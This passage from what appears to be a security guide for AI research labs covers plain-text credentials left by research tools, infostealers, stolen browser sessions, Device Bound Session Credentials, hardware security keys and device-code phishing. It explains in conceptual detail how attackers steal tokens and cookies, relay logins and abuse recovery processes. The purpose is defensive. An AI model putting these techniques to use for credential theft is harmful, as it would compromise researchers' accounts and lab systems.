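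A lab can block the domains of Microsoft's tunnel service without breaking GitHub or editor updates. However, the tunnels are a convenient way to work from home, and researchers who depend on them may turn to a public tunnel service that the lab knows even less about. The lab should therefore offer an SSH gateway or VPN before it blocks the tunnels. The block has to be on the laptop itself, because the office firewall doesn't cover a laptop on a home network. Restricting outbound SSH to known hosts would have cut off the Claude Code backdoor, but each new cloud GPU provider must be added to the list before anyone can log in to it.

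## Credentials that research tools leave in plain text

The malware in the LiteLLM and agent-framework attacks could collect many credentials just by reading files and environment variables. Research tools often keep keys there as plain text, which lets programs log in unattended. A training job that starts on a cluster at 3 a.m., for example, couldn't save its results if it had to wait for someone to type a password.

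### What a workstation stores

The table describes a typical Linux workstation, where ~ is the researcher's home directory. "By default" means the tool saves the credential during normal use, and "by choice" means the researcher writes it there herself or picks a method that saves it there.

| Credential | What writes it, and where | What it gives access to | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
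| Model-hub token (Hugging Face) | The login command, by default, in ~/.cache/huggingface | Private models and datasets, sometimes with the right to change them | Renewed while in use after a browser login; until deleted if pasted |
| Experiment-tracker key (Weights & Biases) | The login command, by default, in ~/.netrc | Every organisation the user belongs to | Until deleted |
| Amazon cloud, permanent key | "aws configure", by choice, in ~/.aws/credentials | Whatever the user's cloud account allows | No expiry |
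| Amazon cloud, temporary login | "aws login", by default, in ~/.aws/login/cache | The same | 15 minutes, renewable for up to 12 hours |
| Google cloud login | The gcloud tool, by default, in ~/.config/gcloud | Whatever the user's cloud account allows | Until revoked, unless the organisation sets a limit |
| Kubernetes cluster configuration | Cluster tools or an administrator, usually in ~/.kube/config | The user's rights on the cluster | Depends on the key or token inside |
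| Container-registry login | "docker login", by default if no keychain is set up, in ~/.docker/config.json | Private container images, often with the right to replace them | As long as the password or token |
| Package-publishing token (PyPI) | The researcher, by choice, in ~/.pypirc | Releases of one project or of all her projects | Until deleted |
| Environment file (.env) | The researcher, by choice, in the project folder | Whatever its keys open | As long as each key |
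| Shell history | The shell, by default, when she types a key into a command | Whatever the key opens | As long as the key |
| Notebook output | Jupyter, by default, when a cell prints a key and she saves the notebook | Whatever the key opens | As long as the key |

According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the login command asks the user to approve the login in a browser and then saves a token on her machine. The token expires, but the tool renews it for as long as she keeps using it. Any script or library that contacts the hub uses the saved token, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*.

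The access a stolen hub token gives depends on its type. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a read token covers every private repository that the user can read, including her organisation's. A write token also lets its holder change the repositories that the user can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources that the user selected when she created it.

Weights & Biases is a widely used experiment tracker. The Kempner Institute's guide for Harvard researchers, *Weights & Biases*, notes that the tracker's login command adds the API key to .netrc, a text file where several command-line programs look for passwords. Weights & Biases' *Manage API keys* advises users not to store keys in plain text configuration files, but the login command does roughly that. A personal key works for every organisation its owner belongs to, so a researcher who moves from a university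 to a company and keeps her old account may have one key that gives access to the run histories of both.

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, no longer recommends permanent access keys, but its tools still accept them, and a key created years ago still works until somebody deletes it. Google's tool can leave two sets of credentials on one machine, because it stores the login for its own commands separately from the login for the user's programs. Google Cloud states that tokens from the second set cover all its cloud services by default, subject to the user's own permissions. *Google Cloud Application default credentials vs your personal gcloud credentials* (2020) found that the first set included a readable refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens. Logging out of the Google website on a stolen laptop doesn't necessarily cancel either set.

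A Kubernetes configuration file specifies how a researcher's tools reach a cluster and log in. It can contain her unencrypted private key, as Banzai Cloud explains, or name a helper program that fetches a short-lived credential when she needs one. Researchers often receive such a file from a colleague or a cluster administrator and copy it to each machine they use, so one key may be on several disks. Docker's login file only encodes credentials in base64, which anyone can reverse.

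Researchers sometimes save copies of their credentials by accident. Hugging Face recommends passing a token through an environment variable to keep it out of the shell history, the file that records the commands a user types. But if a researcher sets the variable by typing the token at the prompt, the shell normally records that command too. She can avoid this by running the login command and entering the token when prompted. If she types a key as part of a command on a shared machine, other users can often see it in the list of running programs while the command runs, as Weights & Biases warns.

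Keys in notebook outputs are easy to overlook because the researcher may never have typed them. If she prints all her environment variables to find out why a job fails, Jupyter saves them in the notebook, including any keys. Pushing the notebook to a public repository then publishes the keys. Deleting the cell afterwards doesn't remove them from the repository's history, so she has to revoke them. A team can have Git strip notebook outputs before each commit, but this also removes plots that some researchers want to keep.

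### Environment variables and disk encryption

File permissions protect these files, as they do SSH keys, from other users but not from malware running under the researcher's own account. Moving a key into an environment variable doesn't solve this, because every program she starts from the same terminal receives a copy of the variable, and on Linux, other programs running under her account can normally read it too. Disk encryption protects the keys if somebody steals the laptop while it is switched off, but while the laptop is running, the system decrypts files for every permitted program.

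### How often secrets reach public places

A configured secret is one that a developer has given to a service for normal use. It is exposed if people who shouldn't see it can read it, and valid if the service still accepts it. It is abused only if an intruder uses it. Surveys of leaked secrets mostly measure exposure, and readers can easily mistake their totals for counts of break-ins.

The largest survey of model hubs, *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), collected 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. These are small web applications that people build around models, and Hugging Face calls them Spaces. On Hugging Face, 132,853 applications used 253,755 configured secrets. Developers had entered these secrets in the platform's settings, as Hugging Face recommends, which keeps the values out of the published code, so they aren't leaks.

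Some of these secrets still became public through logs. Hugging Face showed the log button only to an application's developers, but Gu and colleagues found that any user could request the logs of a public application directly. The platform masked only its own tokens in the logs, so an OpenAI or Amazon key remained readable if the application printed it.

The researchers' analysis program flagged 936 applications whose code seemed to write a secret to the log. They checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed 94 leaks. Many of the false alarms came from code that printed only the first few characters of a key, or printed the key only after an error. If the sample is typical, about 176 of the 936 applications leaked a secret, or roughly one in 750 of the applications that used secrets. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers also checked 100 high-risk applications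 that the program hadn't flagged and found two more leaks.

Developers who wrote tokens directly into their code caused many more exposures. Across the three platforms, a scanner found 3,418 different tokens in the code and container images of 4,846 applications. These included 662 RSA private keys, the most common type, and 125 Hugging Face keys. Most were in source code on Hugging Face, even though the platform itself scans for secrets.

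Container images spread tokens further because developers build new images on top of old ones. An official Replicate application had an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account in its image, and Gu and colleagues found the same token in the images of 76 other applications. The developers of those applications may not have known about the token, and checking only their own code wouldn't have revealed it, so a lab should also scan the finished image before publishing it.

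The study doesn't report how many of the exposed tokens still worked or whether anyone had abused them. It also found that 138 applications logged credentials that visitors had typed in, such as their OpenAI keys. A researcher who pastes a key into a stranger's demo application can therefore expose it even if the developer means well.

Surveys of ordinary code repositories give much larger totals. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian counted about 23.8 million hard-coded secrets in public GitHub commits from 2024, 25% more than in the previous year. About 4.6% of the public repositories GitGuardian scanned contained at least one. These figures cover all kinds of software, and GitGuardian sells secret detection. Kenney and colleagues add that detecting a secret doesn't show it was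 live or exploited, though they cite older research that found many secrets on GitHub still valid long after developers had published them.

In November 2025, Wiz reported that 65% of 50 leading private AI companies had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. The figure counts companies, not secrets, so a company that leaked one secret counts as much as one that leaked fifty. It also doesn't show whether intruders used any of the leaked secrets.

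In 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that somebody had gained unauthorised access to secrets stored for Spaces, and it advised affected users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure shows access to the secret store, but not that the intruder copied every secret or used any of them. Developers who had followed the platform's advice on storing keys still had to replace them, because somebody had got into the central store they relied on.

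These numbers don't measure how many keys malware could read on a researcher's laptop. A stealer running under her account can copy a token from her home directory even if the token has never appeared in a public repository, a log or an image. Scanning public code for secrets is therefore no substitute for storing fewer credentials on the disk.

### Narrower tokens

A lab can give each token fewer rights to limit what a thief gains. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use, such as one for the laptop and another for a cloud notebook. If malware copies the laptop's token, the researcher can revoke it without stopping jobs that use other tokens.

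Hugging Face accepts all types of token by default. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* describes how organisations on its paid plans can accept only fine-grained tokens, or require an administrator to approve each one. Approval gives the security team a list of who can reach the lab's models, but a researcher who wants to try a private model on a Friday evening may have to wait until Monday. The lab could reduce the temptation to borrow a colleague's token while waiting by approving standard read-only tokens in advance and reviewing only requests for write access.

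Weights & Biases lets its enterprise cloud customers accept only keys created for their organisation. In the earlier example, this would protect the company if the thief had found the researcher's personal key on an old university machine, but not if the thief had found the company's key on her laptop.

Narrow rights also make it simpler to revoke a token, but it still has to be revoked in the right place. Hugging Face's logout command deletes the tokens stored on the machine, but a copy that a thief has already made still works. If an organisation's administrator revokes a token, the token loses access to that organisation but still works elsewhere. The hub lets anyone who finds a leaked token cancel it completely by submitting it to a special address, without any rights over the account. A security team that recovers a batch of stolen tokens can therefore cancel them all at once and leave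 Hugging Face to notify the owners.

### Shorter-lived tokens

If a thief copies a token at a uniformly random moment in its lifetime, half of that lifetime remains on average. That is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token, so the thief has 2,160 times as long to use the 90-day token.

Many tokens last much longer than 90 days. By default, GitHub limits its fine-grained tokens to 366 days, while its older "classic" tokens don't have to expire. If a token never expires, a thief can use it until somebody notices and revokes it. LiteLLM's master key still worked four and a half months after its exposure.

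How much a short token lifetime helps depends on how soon the thief uses the token. Under the same assumption, the chance that a stolen token still works after a delay is one minus the ratio of the delay to the token's lifetime. In the Nx attack, the intruder was using the contributor's credentials 50 seconds after the malicious install began, so a one-hour token would have had about a 99% chance of still working. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the first reported tests of stolen Amazon keys came about four and a half hours after the malicious upload. A one-hour token stolen during installation would normally have expired by then, but a 90-day token would almost certainly have worked.

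The calculation also assumes that the thief can't renew the token. In November 2025, AWS introduced "aws login" so that developers could use their normal browser login instead of creating permanent keys (AWS, 2025). The resulting credentials expire after 15 minutes, but the tools renew them for up to 12 hours. AWS's *Login credentials provider* explains that the refresh token is in the same local file as the credentials. A thief who copies the file can probably keep renewing them until the session ends, which takes six hours on average if the session lasts 12. That is much longer than 15 minutes, but still only 1/180 of the 45 days left on a 90-day token.

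A week-long training run can fail when its credentials expire after 12 hours, so the researcher may be tempted to put a permanent key on the cluster. On Amazon's cloud, the lab can instead give the machine its own identity, called a role, which gives the job fresh temporary credentials for as long as it runs. Malware on the machine can request these credentials too, as the agent-framework malware tried to do on Microsoft's cloud, so the role should allow little more than reading the training data and writing checkpoints.

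Build services can avoid stored publishing tokens in a similar way. With Hugging Face's Trusted Publishers, the build service proves its identity at the start of each run and receives a short-lived hub token. PyPI offers the same for packages. A researcher who publishes this way doesn't need a publishing token on her laptop, though an intruder who can change the build instructions can still publish a malicious release.

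### Keychains and credential helpers

A keychain is an encrypted store that the operating system unlocks when the user logs in. A stealer that only copies files from a list gets an encrypted database instead of a readable token. Some command-line tools already save logins in the system keychain, including the one for Heroku, an application hosting service. But Heroku warns in its documentation that this doesn't remove older copies from .netrc, so a lab that moves its researchers to keychains also has to search for the old files and revoke the keys in them.

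Many GPU servers have no desktop session and often no working keychain, so tools there tend to store credentials in text files. A researcher's laptop may therefore be well protected while a copy of its key is readable in her home directory on the cluster. If she uses a separate key on each machine, a theft on the cluster at least doesn't expose the laptop's key.

A credential helper is a program that a tool runs when it needs to log in. The helper might fetch the secret from a keychain or obtain a temporary token from the organisation's login service. How well the secret is protected depends on the helper. Git's "store" helper, for example, writes the password to a text file, and AWS warns that credentials from an outside store are only as secure as that store.

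Helpers create another risk, because a Kubernetes configuration file can specify which program to run. An attacker who persuades a researcher to use a malicious file could make her tools start any program the attacker chooses. Kubernetes' *Restricting executables invoked by kubeconfigs via exec plugin allowList added to kuberc* (2026) describes a test feature in version 1.35 that lets the user list the helpers her tools may start. A lab could list only its approved login helper.

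Malware on a running machine can also use the credential helper. If the researcher's training script can obtain a cloud token by running a command, a malicious package under her account can usually run the same command. AWS documents how to make its command-line tool pass login credentials to other programs, because older software needs this. On Linux desktops, most programs in the user's session can likewise request secrets from an unlocked keychain. macOS can prompt the user before another application reads a keychain item, but she may click "Always Allow" to stop the prompts.

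Keychains and helpers still make theft harder. The malware has to run while the session is open and call the right helper, whereas stealing credentials from files requires only a list of common locations. If the helper issues temporary tokens, the login service can also record each request, and disconnecting the machine stops the malware from getting more. AWS, for instance, logs when a user starts a command-line login and when her tools request tokens. A defender could look for a login that started while the researcher was asleep, although an overnight job may produce similar records.

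Keeping the secret off the machine that runs the untrusted code is safer. Kenney and colleagues tested a system for AI agents that does this, made by their own company, Corvic. The agent names the service to contact, and a separate component adds the key after the request leaves the agent's environment. In 16 checks, the researchers found no key in the places they searched, including environment variables and common credential files, while an authorised request to GitHub still worked. The key also didn't reach three outside test sites or two unrelated services.

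The test was small, and the company was evaluating its own product. The design also requires each service to be set up correctly. In one experiment, a request to an economic-data service failed because the system put the key in the wrong part of the request. A program that never sees the key can still misuse the access the key provides. If the connection allows deleting a model repository, malicious code could delete it through the connection, so the lab still has to restrict what each connection may do.

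## Infostealers and stolen browser sessions

Keychains and short-lived tokens protect the credentials that command-line tools use, but not a researcher's browser sessions. An infostealer on her machine can copy her logged-in sessions for mail, the code host and the cloud console. The thief can then use those accounts even if she always logs in with a second factor.

### From login to cookie

When a researcher opens her lab's single sign-on page, she enters her password and confirms the login on her phone. The server checks both, creates a session (a record that she has logged in), and sends her browser a cookie with a long random string that identifies the session. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to every later request to that site. The server uses the string to find her session, then returns her data. She doesn't have to enter her password or use her phone again until the session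 ends, perhaps days later.

When a thief loads a copy of the cookie into another browser, that browser sends the same string, so the server finds the same session. The thief doesn't need the second factor, because the server checked it before the theft and normally won't check it again.

Websites can stop scripts on a page from reading a cookie and restrict it to encrypted connections. Delitz (2025) notes in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* that these settings don't stop malware on the machine from reading the browser's own files.

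The single sign-on cookie is especially valuable because the login page usually accepts it in place of a password when the researcher opens another site. A thief who has the cookie may get into services she hasn't used for weeks.

### Infostealers, relay pages and device codes

An infostealer runs on the researcher's machine. It copies cookies from the browser's files or memory and can take every session at once. According to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), it can also wait for her to log in to more accounts.

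A relay page can steal a session without malware on the researcher's machine. Like TA419's fake Microsoft window, it passes her password and one-time code to the real site and keeps the cookie that the site returns. The attacker gets only that one login, but endpoint detection software has little to record beyond a visit to a web page. A passkey stops this method but doesn't protect a session that malware copies after the login.

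Device-code phishing misuses a login method meant for devices on which typing a password is awkward, such as shared displays. *Trusted Login, Stolen Session* (Singh, Chadha and Kumar, 2026) describes a campaign in which the attacker started such a login and showed the code on a phishing page. Victims entered the code on Microsoft's genuine page and completed the login, which gave the attacker access tokens. In some cases, the attacker also registered a device on the victim's account within ten minutes, which can preserve the attacker's access.

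Singh and colleagues recommend restricting device-code logins. A research lab may find a complete ban difficult, because people use these codes to log in to cloud tools from GPU servers that have no browser. The lab could instead allow these logins only for the staff and tools that need them.

Singh and colleagues also cite the security-training company KnowBe4, which counted a 139% rise in relay activity against Microsoft 365 logins over six months. Without a starting number, this figure doesn't show how common relay phishing is.

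### The trade in stolen logs

Infostealer developers commonly rent out their programs, so their customers don't need to write malware. The customers spread the programs through phishing emails, pirated software and malicious advertisements. Each infection produces a "log", an archive that typically contains the victim's cookies, saved passwords and system details. Delitz describes marketplaces where buyers can search such logs for active cookies from a particular service, such as Amazon's cloud console.

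The person who infects a researcher's computer may have no interest in AI and may not know where she works. Someone who buys the stolen log can later identify her employer from the web addresses in it. Cookies expire, so the buyer has to use them fairly soon, but saved passwords may work for years.

Microsoft counted about 394,000 Windows computers infected with the infostealer Lumma over two months in spring 2025. Criminals have since used interest in AI to spread infostealers. Singh and colleagues describe an advertised "Awesome AI Windows Plugin" that installed the infostealer Vidar. One campaign in March 2026 targeted more than 66,000 devices, though Microsoft thought most of the affected machines belonged to consumers. Other attackers set up a fake GitHub repository for DeepSeek V4 within about 45 minutes of the model's preview, and downloads from the repository also installed Vidar.

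An infected home computer can expose a work account through browser synchronisation. Suppose a researcher signs in to her personal Google account in Chrome on her work laptop and lets Chrome save her passwords. Chrome can then copy her work passwords to the family computer, where a child may install a pirated game that contains an infostealer. Synchronisation doesn't normally copy cookies, so the thief would still need her second factor. But if she has read her work mail on the family computer, the thief can steal that session too.

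Okta, a company that sells login services, connected a 2023 breach of its support system to a similar mistake. An employee had used a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the profile had saved the password of a service account. Okta thought someone had most likely compromised the employee's personal account or device. The intruder then found session tokens in files that customers had sent to support and used them to take over five customers' sessions.

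A lab can block personal profiles in the browsers it manages and accept logins only from enrolled machines. Staff who check the lab's chat from a home computer would then need a work device at home.

### The CircleCI breach

CircleCI runs a service that builds and tests other companies' software. According to CircleCI (2023), malware infected an engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022, and the company's antivirus software didn't detect it. The malware stole a single sign-on session that the engineer had opened using two-factor authentication. The attacker then used it from another location to impersonate the engineer.

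The engineer could create access tokens for CircleCI's production systems as part of their job, and the attacker used this ability to enter some of those systems. The attacker apparently explored the systems on 19 December and copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys on 22 December. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the attacker also took encryption keys from a running program.

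CircleCI began investigating only on 29 December, after a customer reported suspicious activity involving GitHub. On 4 January 2023, 19 days after the infection, it shut off the engineer's access and told all customers to replace the secrets they had stored with it. An AI lab that kept a model-hub token there would have had to replace it even if nobody had attacked its own machines.

When CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported intrusions into other systems. The company couldn't see how the attacker used stolen keys elsewhere, so the true number may be higher.

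### Cookie encryption on Windows, macOS and Linux

The engineer probably used a Mac, because the malicious files that CircleCI listed include a macOS disk image and application. Most large infection counts are for Windows computers, but browsers on macOS and Linux also store sessions that malware can copy.

Browsers such as Chrome encrypt their cookie files, but this protects the cookies only if other programs can't get the key. On Windows, Chrome traditionally used a system service that decrypts data for any program running under the user's account. In 2024, it added App-Bound Encryption, which is meant to release the key only to Chrome. SpyCloud's *What to know about Google Chrome DBSC* cites infostealers that already bypass it. SpyCloud has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells warnings about stolen credentials, but Ackerman and colleagues at Google, which develops Chrome,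 also say that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system.

On macOS, Chrome keeps its encryption key in the Keychain. Atomic Stealer, which criminals have rented out since 2023, gets around the Keychain's access prompts by showing a fake system window that asks for the user's password. An unexpected password request after installing something may therefore be a sign of theft.

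On Linux, Chrome normally keeps its cookie encryption key in the desktop's keyring, where it is no safer than the tokens stored there. If there is no keyring, Chrome uses the same fixed key on every machine. Firefox doesn't encrypt its cookie file. A malicious Python package can therefore steal browser sessions as well as token files. GPU servers rarely have a browser, so this risk mostly concerns laptops and desktops.

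### Short sessions and additional checks

Websites can end sessions sooner. The CircleCI attacker's first recorded activity in the production systems came three days after the infection, by which time a cookie with a 12-hour limit would have expired. But malware still on the laptop could have copied a newer one. Short sessions help more against people who buy logs, since they may receive a cookie days after the theft. Shorter sessions also mean more login prompts, and a researcher who approves several a day may stop reading them.

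After the breach, CircleCI began requiring employees with production access to pass another identity check before using it, which is called step-up authentication. A thief with only a cookie can't pass this check. A lab could require a touch on a hardware key before anyone creates an access token, adds an SSH key or downloads model weights. The thief could still read whatever needs no extra check, such as private code and chat. Malware on the laptop could also wait until the researcher passes the check and then act through her session.

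Another defence is to compare a session's IP address and browser details with those recorded at login. CircleCI's attacker connected through data centres and VPN providers, which might have triggered an alert. But researchers also use VPNs and cloud machines, so a strict rule would often lock them out. Delitz considers this kind of detection ineffective because browsers now hide many identifying details for privacy and criminals use special browsers to imitate the victim's. That seems too strong, because some thieves won't bother to imitate the victim's browser. Checking for a key stored in the laptop's hardware is more reliable because a thief can't copy the key.

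### How Device Bound Session Credentials work

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a proposed web standard that Google designed with Microsoft's help, makes a stolen cookie expire quickly. After a normal login, the website asks the browser to register a key for the session. The browser creates a key pair and keeps the private key in secure hardware (the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on Windows or the Secure Enclave on a Mac). The browser signs a challenge from the site and sends back the signature with the public key. The site stores the public key and issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.

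When this cookie expires, the browser renews it without involving the user. Helme, in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, explains that the renewal takes two exchanges with the site:

1. The browser holds back the request that needs the cookie and contacts the site's refresh address.
2. The site replies with a new challenge.
3. The hardware signs the challenge with the private key, and the browser returns the signature.
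4. The site checks the signature against the stored public key and issues a new cookie.
5. The browser sends the request it had held back.

A thief on another machine can't produce the signature, so a stolen five-minute cookie works for at most five minutes. That can be long enough for a fast attack like the one on Nx. Sites therefore need a further check before letting anyone use a session to create a permanent token.

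Much shorter cookie lifetimes may not be practical. In *Introducing dbsc.dev*, Helme reports that he couldn't set the lifetime on his demonstration site below three minutes without reaching limits on how often the TPM would sign.

Ackerman and colleagues say that Google has seen a significant reduction in theft of sessions protected by DBSC, but they give no figures.

### Which browsers and login services support DBSC

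The table shows desktop support in early October 2026, based mainly on Delitz's list.

| Browser | Windows | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes, with a TPM | Gradual rollout since version 147 | No |
| Edge | Probably, since version 147 | Probably, since version 147 | No |
| Firefox | No | No | No |
| Safari | Not available | No | Not available |

Microsoft (2026) lists DBSC as a feature of Edge 147 but doesn't name the operating systems, so the entries for Windows and macOS are based on the code that Edge shares with Chrome. An up-to-date browser on a Mac may still lack this protection. Helme found in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that Google had placed his browser in a comparison group with the necessary key service switched off.

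In its February 2026 *Intent to Ship*, Chromium promised eventual DBSC support on all of Chrome's platforms, but for now a researcher on Linux gets ordinary cookies. Firefox seems unlikely to add DBSC soon, because Mozilla has taken a negative position on it. In *Device-Bound Session Credentials Analysis*, Thomson (2025) proposed that the standards body's technical reviewers call the design unsatisfactory, and suggested one closer to how cookies already work.

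Each website also has to add DBSC to its own login system. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that Google Workspace, the company's office service for organisations, now uses DBSC by default for Chrome on Windows. It covers only new sessions, so people who were already logged in have to sign out and back in to be protected. Administrators can require DBSC for certain desktop web applications, but Google's *Prevent cookie theft with session binding* says this requirement doesn't apply to mobile apps or APIs.

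Okta took part in tests of DBSC and has developed its own feature, *Device-Bound SSO*, which uses hardware to protect sessions on machines that an organisation has joined to Okta. In early 2026, Okta offered it to some customers as an early release for macOS and Windows. Microsoft has worked on the DBSC standard, but that work will protect logins through Entra, its login service, only if Entra also issues device-bound cookies.

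If either side lacks support, the site normally falls back to an ordinary cookie without telling the user. This lets sites introduce DBSC without locking anyone out, but a lab can't assume its staff have the protection. It should check each important service and browser, starting with the single sign-on page and the code host.

### What DBSC can't stop

DBSC doesn't prevent an attacker from acting through the researcher's own laptop. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), acknowledges that any program running under her account will probably still be able to request signatures. The attacker can then download private code through her session while the laptop is on. Because this activity comes from her laptop, defenders have a better chance of detecting it than if the attacker used a copied cookie elsewhere.

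Malware that is already present at login can do more lasting damage by registering a key that the attacker controls, so that the session works on the attacker's machine. The site can't detect this from the key alone, because DBSC doesn't prove that a key is in hardware. A relay page creates a similar problem, since the site communicates with the attacker's browser and would bind the session to it.

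Single sign-on creates another gap. A researcher who is already logged in at the central page can usually open a new site without a password. Malware can imitate this process, start a session at the new site and register a key that it can send to the attacker. The draft addresses this by making the new site use the same hardware key as the central login. In April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues still listed this solution as future work.

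A lab that finds an infostealer still has to end the researcher's sessions at the login service and at each important site. She should change her passwords and log in again from a clean machine, because malware on the old one could steal the new sessions too. The lab also has to revoke tokens stored in files, which DBSC doesn't protect.

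## Hardware security keys and the gaps they leave

A hardware security key protects the login, while device-bound cookies protect the session that follows. The key is a small USB or wireless device that stores private keys and signs login challenges. It uses FIDO2, a set of open standards that also covers passkeys stored on a phone or laptop. A fake login page can't get a usable signature from the key, but attackers can reach a researcher's accounts in other ways, and many of her programs log in without it.

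### A FIDO2 login step by step

A researcher first registers her security key with the lab's login site. The site sends her browser a random challenge and the domain name that the new credential is for. She touches the device, which creates a key pair for that domain and returns the public key. The site stores the public key with her account, and the private key stays on the device. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) sets out what happens at each later login:

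1. The site sends a new random challenge and asks for a signature from the credential for its domain.
2. The browser checks that the open page belongs to that domain. It then writes a short statement containing the challenge and the page's address.
3. The browser passes a hash of the statement to the security key, which looks for a credential for that domain and waits for a touch.
4. The security key signs the hash together with its own record, which contains a hash of the domain and notes that somebody touched the device.
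5. The site checks the challenge, address, domain and touch, then verifies the signature with the stored public key.

An attacker might copy the lab's login page to a similar address and forward a genuine challenge from the real site. If the fake page requests the credential for the lab's domain, the browser refuses at step 2. If it requests one for its own domain, the security key finds no matching credential at step 3. A faulty browser might let the request through, but the signed statement would contain the fake page's address, and the real site would reject it at step 5. Chromium's *clientDataJSON* warns developers that their sites must check the address for this reason, and must check the challenge so that nobody can reuse an old signature.

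A one-time code isn't tied to a website's address, so it works for whoever enters it on the real site first. The researcher has to recognize a fake login page herself.

Push approvals, in which a researcher confirms a login on her phone, have a similar weakness. In September 2022, an attacker with an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in until the contractor approved a request. Some services now make the user type a number from the login page into the phone, which prevents this kind of careless approval. But a phishing page that relays the login to the real site can show her the number too. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* classes one-time codes and phone approvals as not phishing-resistant, and no longer accepts prompts that only ask the user to compare two numbers and approve.

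The FIDO2 standard also allows credentials stored in software, some of which synchronise between devices. A lab that wants to allow only hardware keys can ask each device at registration for an attestation, which is a signed statement about the device's model.

### Twilio and Cloudflare in 2022

On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, received text messages within one minute. Cloudflare (2022) reports that the messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, at an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page immediately forwarded passwords to the attacker and then prompted for a one-time code, which the attacker could have used on the real page before it expired.

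Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords, and the attacker tried to use them to log in. The attempts failed because Cloudflare required a security key for every application and didn't use one-time codes.

Around the same time, a very similar attack succeeded at Twilio, a communications company. ITPro's *Cloudflare scuppers Twilio-like cyber attack with hardware keys* reports that the attackers convinced Twilio's staff that they needed to change their passwords. Twilio later counted 209 customers whose data the attackers had accessed.

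The two companies differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But Cloudflare's logs recorded attempts with correct passwords that failed at the security key, which is fairly direct evidence that the key stopped the attacker. Other defences were too slow to stop everyone from clicking, even though employees began reporting the messages within a minute and the security team confirmed two minutes later that company devices were blocking the address. Only three of 76 employees (4%) gave up their passwords, but if Cloudflare had relied on one-time codes, the attacker would probably have entered all three accounts.

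### Fallback methods and account recovery

Cloudflare (2022) said it had allowed only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021. Many organisations keep text messages or app codes as a fallback for people who forget their security key, which attackers can target instead. In August 2025, Proofpoint researchers demonstrated this against Microsoft's login service. Their relay page identified itself as a browser without FIDO2 support, so Microsoft offered the user another method, and the page captured the resulting session.

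The researchers hadn't seen criminals use this trick. Criminals may not need it yet, because ordinary relay pages still work on accounts without security keys. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign that used such pages from 14 to 16 April, with messages about a code of conduct. A lab can close the gap by giving each researcher two security keys and removing the weaker sign-in methods from each account.

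An attacker can also ask the help desk to replace an employee's login credentials. In 2023, somebody phoned the help desk that Cognizant ran for Clorox, a maker of cleaning products, and posed as an employee who couldn't log in. According to Clorox's July 2025 lawsuit, the help desk gave the caller new passwords and reset the second factor without checking the caller's identity. Cognizant denies responsibility. A security key wouldn't have helped if the help desk had been willing to register a new one for the caller.

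A help desk can call the researcher back on a number it already has, or ask her manager to confirm the request in person. A video call is weaker evidence of identity than it used to be. Singh and colleagues cite a report that a North Korean group impersonated executives with faked video and audio on Zoom to get technology staff to download malicious code. The same method could presumably fool a help desk. However, if recovery rules are strict, a researcher who loses both security keys at a conference abroad may be unable to work until she gets home.

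### Device-code logins

In device-code phishing, a researcher enters the attacker's code on a genuine login page and so approves the attacker's login. GitHub's command-line tool also uses device codes for login, so many researchers are used to entering them.

Okta's *Device code phishing* (2026) explains that the login service doesn't verify which program requested a device code, so an attacker can request one in the name of a well-known application. A security key doesn't stop the attack, because the researcher is on the real login site, where the key's address check succeeds. If she is already logged in, she may only have to enter the code and confirm.

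Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes attacks since August 2024 on governments, non-profit organisations and many industries. Device codes expire after 15 minutes, so an attack that sent one by email failed if the victim read it too late. Microsoft reports that in a larger campaign in 2026, the attackers generated the code only when the victim clicked the link, so the victim could open the email at any time.

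Criminals can now rent device code phishing kits. According to Proofpoint's *Device Code Phishing is an Evolution in Identity Takeover*, sellers first advertised one kit, EvilTokens, on Telegram in February 2026. Over ten days that April, Proofpoint saw about seven variants that looked nearly identical. One criminal group, TA4903, has switched almost exclusively to device codes.

Okta cites a 15-fold rise in device-code phishing attacks on Microsoft 365 users since the start of 2026, as measured by Push Security. Okta gives no starting number, and Microsoft found that these attacks hadn't yet reached the scale of other email threats in the first quarter. In the 2026 campaign, the attackers followed up mainly on people in financial, executive or administrative roles. The method would work equally well on researchers, but these reports don't show that attackers have singled them out.

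Proofpoint considers a complete block on device-code logins the strongest defence. It suggests running the rule in report-only mode first, which would show a lab the cluster users it would lock out. If some of them need device codes, the lab can instead restrict where tokens may go. Okta, for example, lets administrators accept token requests for an application only from listed addresses. If only the cluster is listed, an attacker's program elsewhere can't collect the token even after the researcher has approved the login.

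After a successful attack, ending the researcher's sessions may not be enough to shut the attacker out. Microsoft warns that access tokens already issued can keep working for up to an hour, and it recommends temporarily disabling the account.

### Approved applications and stolen sessions

A researcher can also log in safely and then approve a malicious application. In March 2025, attackers posted false security alerts in nearly 12,000 GitHub repositories. The alerts linked to a genuine GitHub page that asked developers to authorise an application with full access to their repositories. It is unclear how many developers approved the application.

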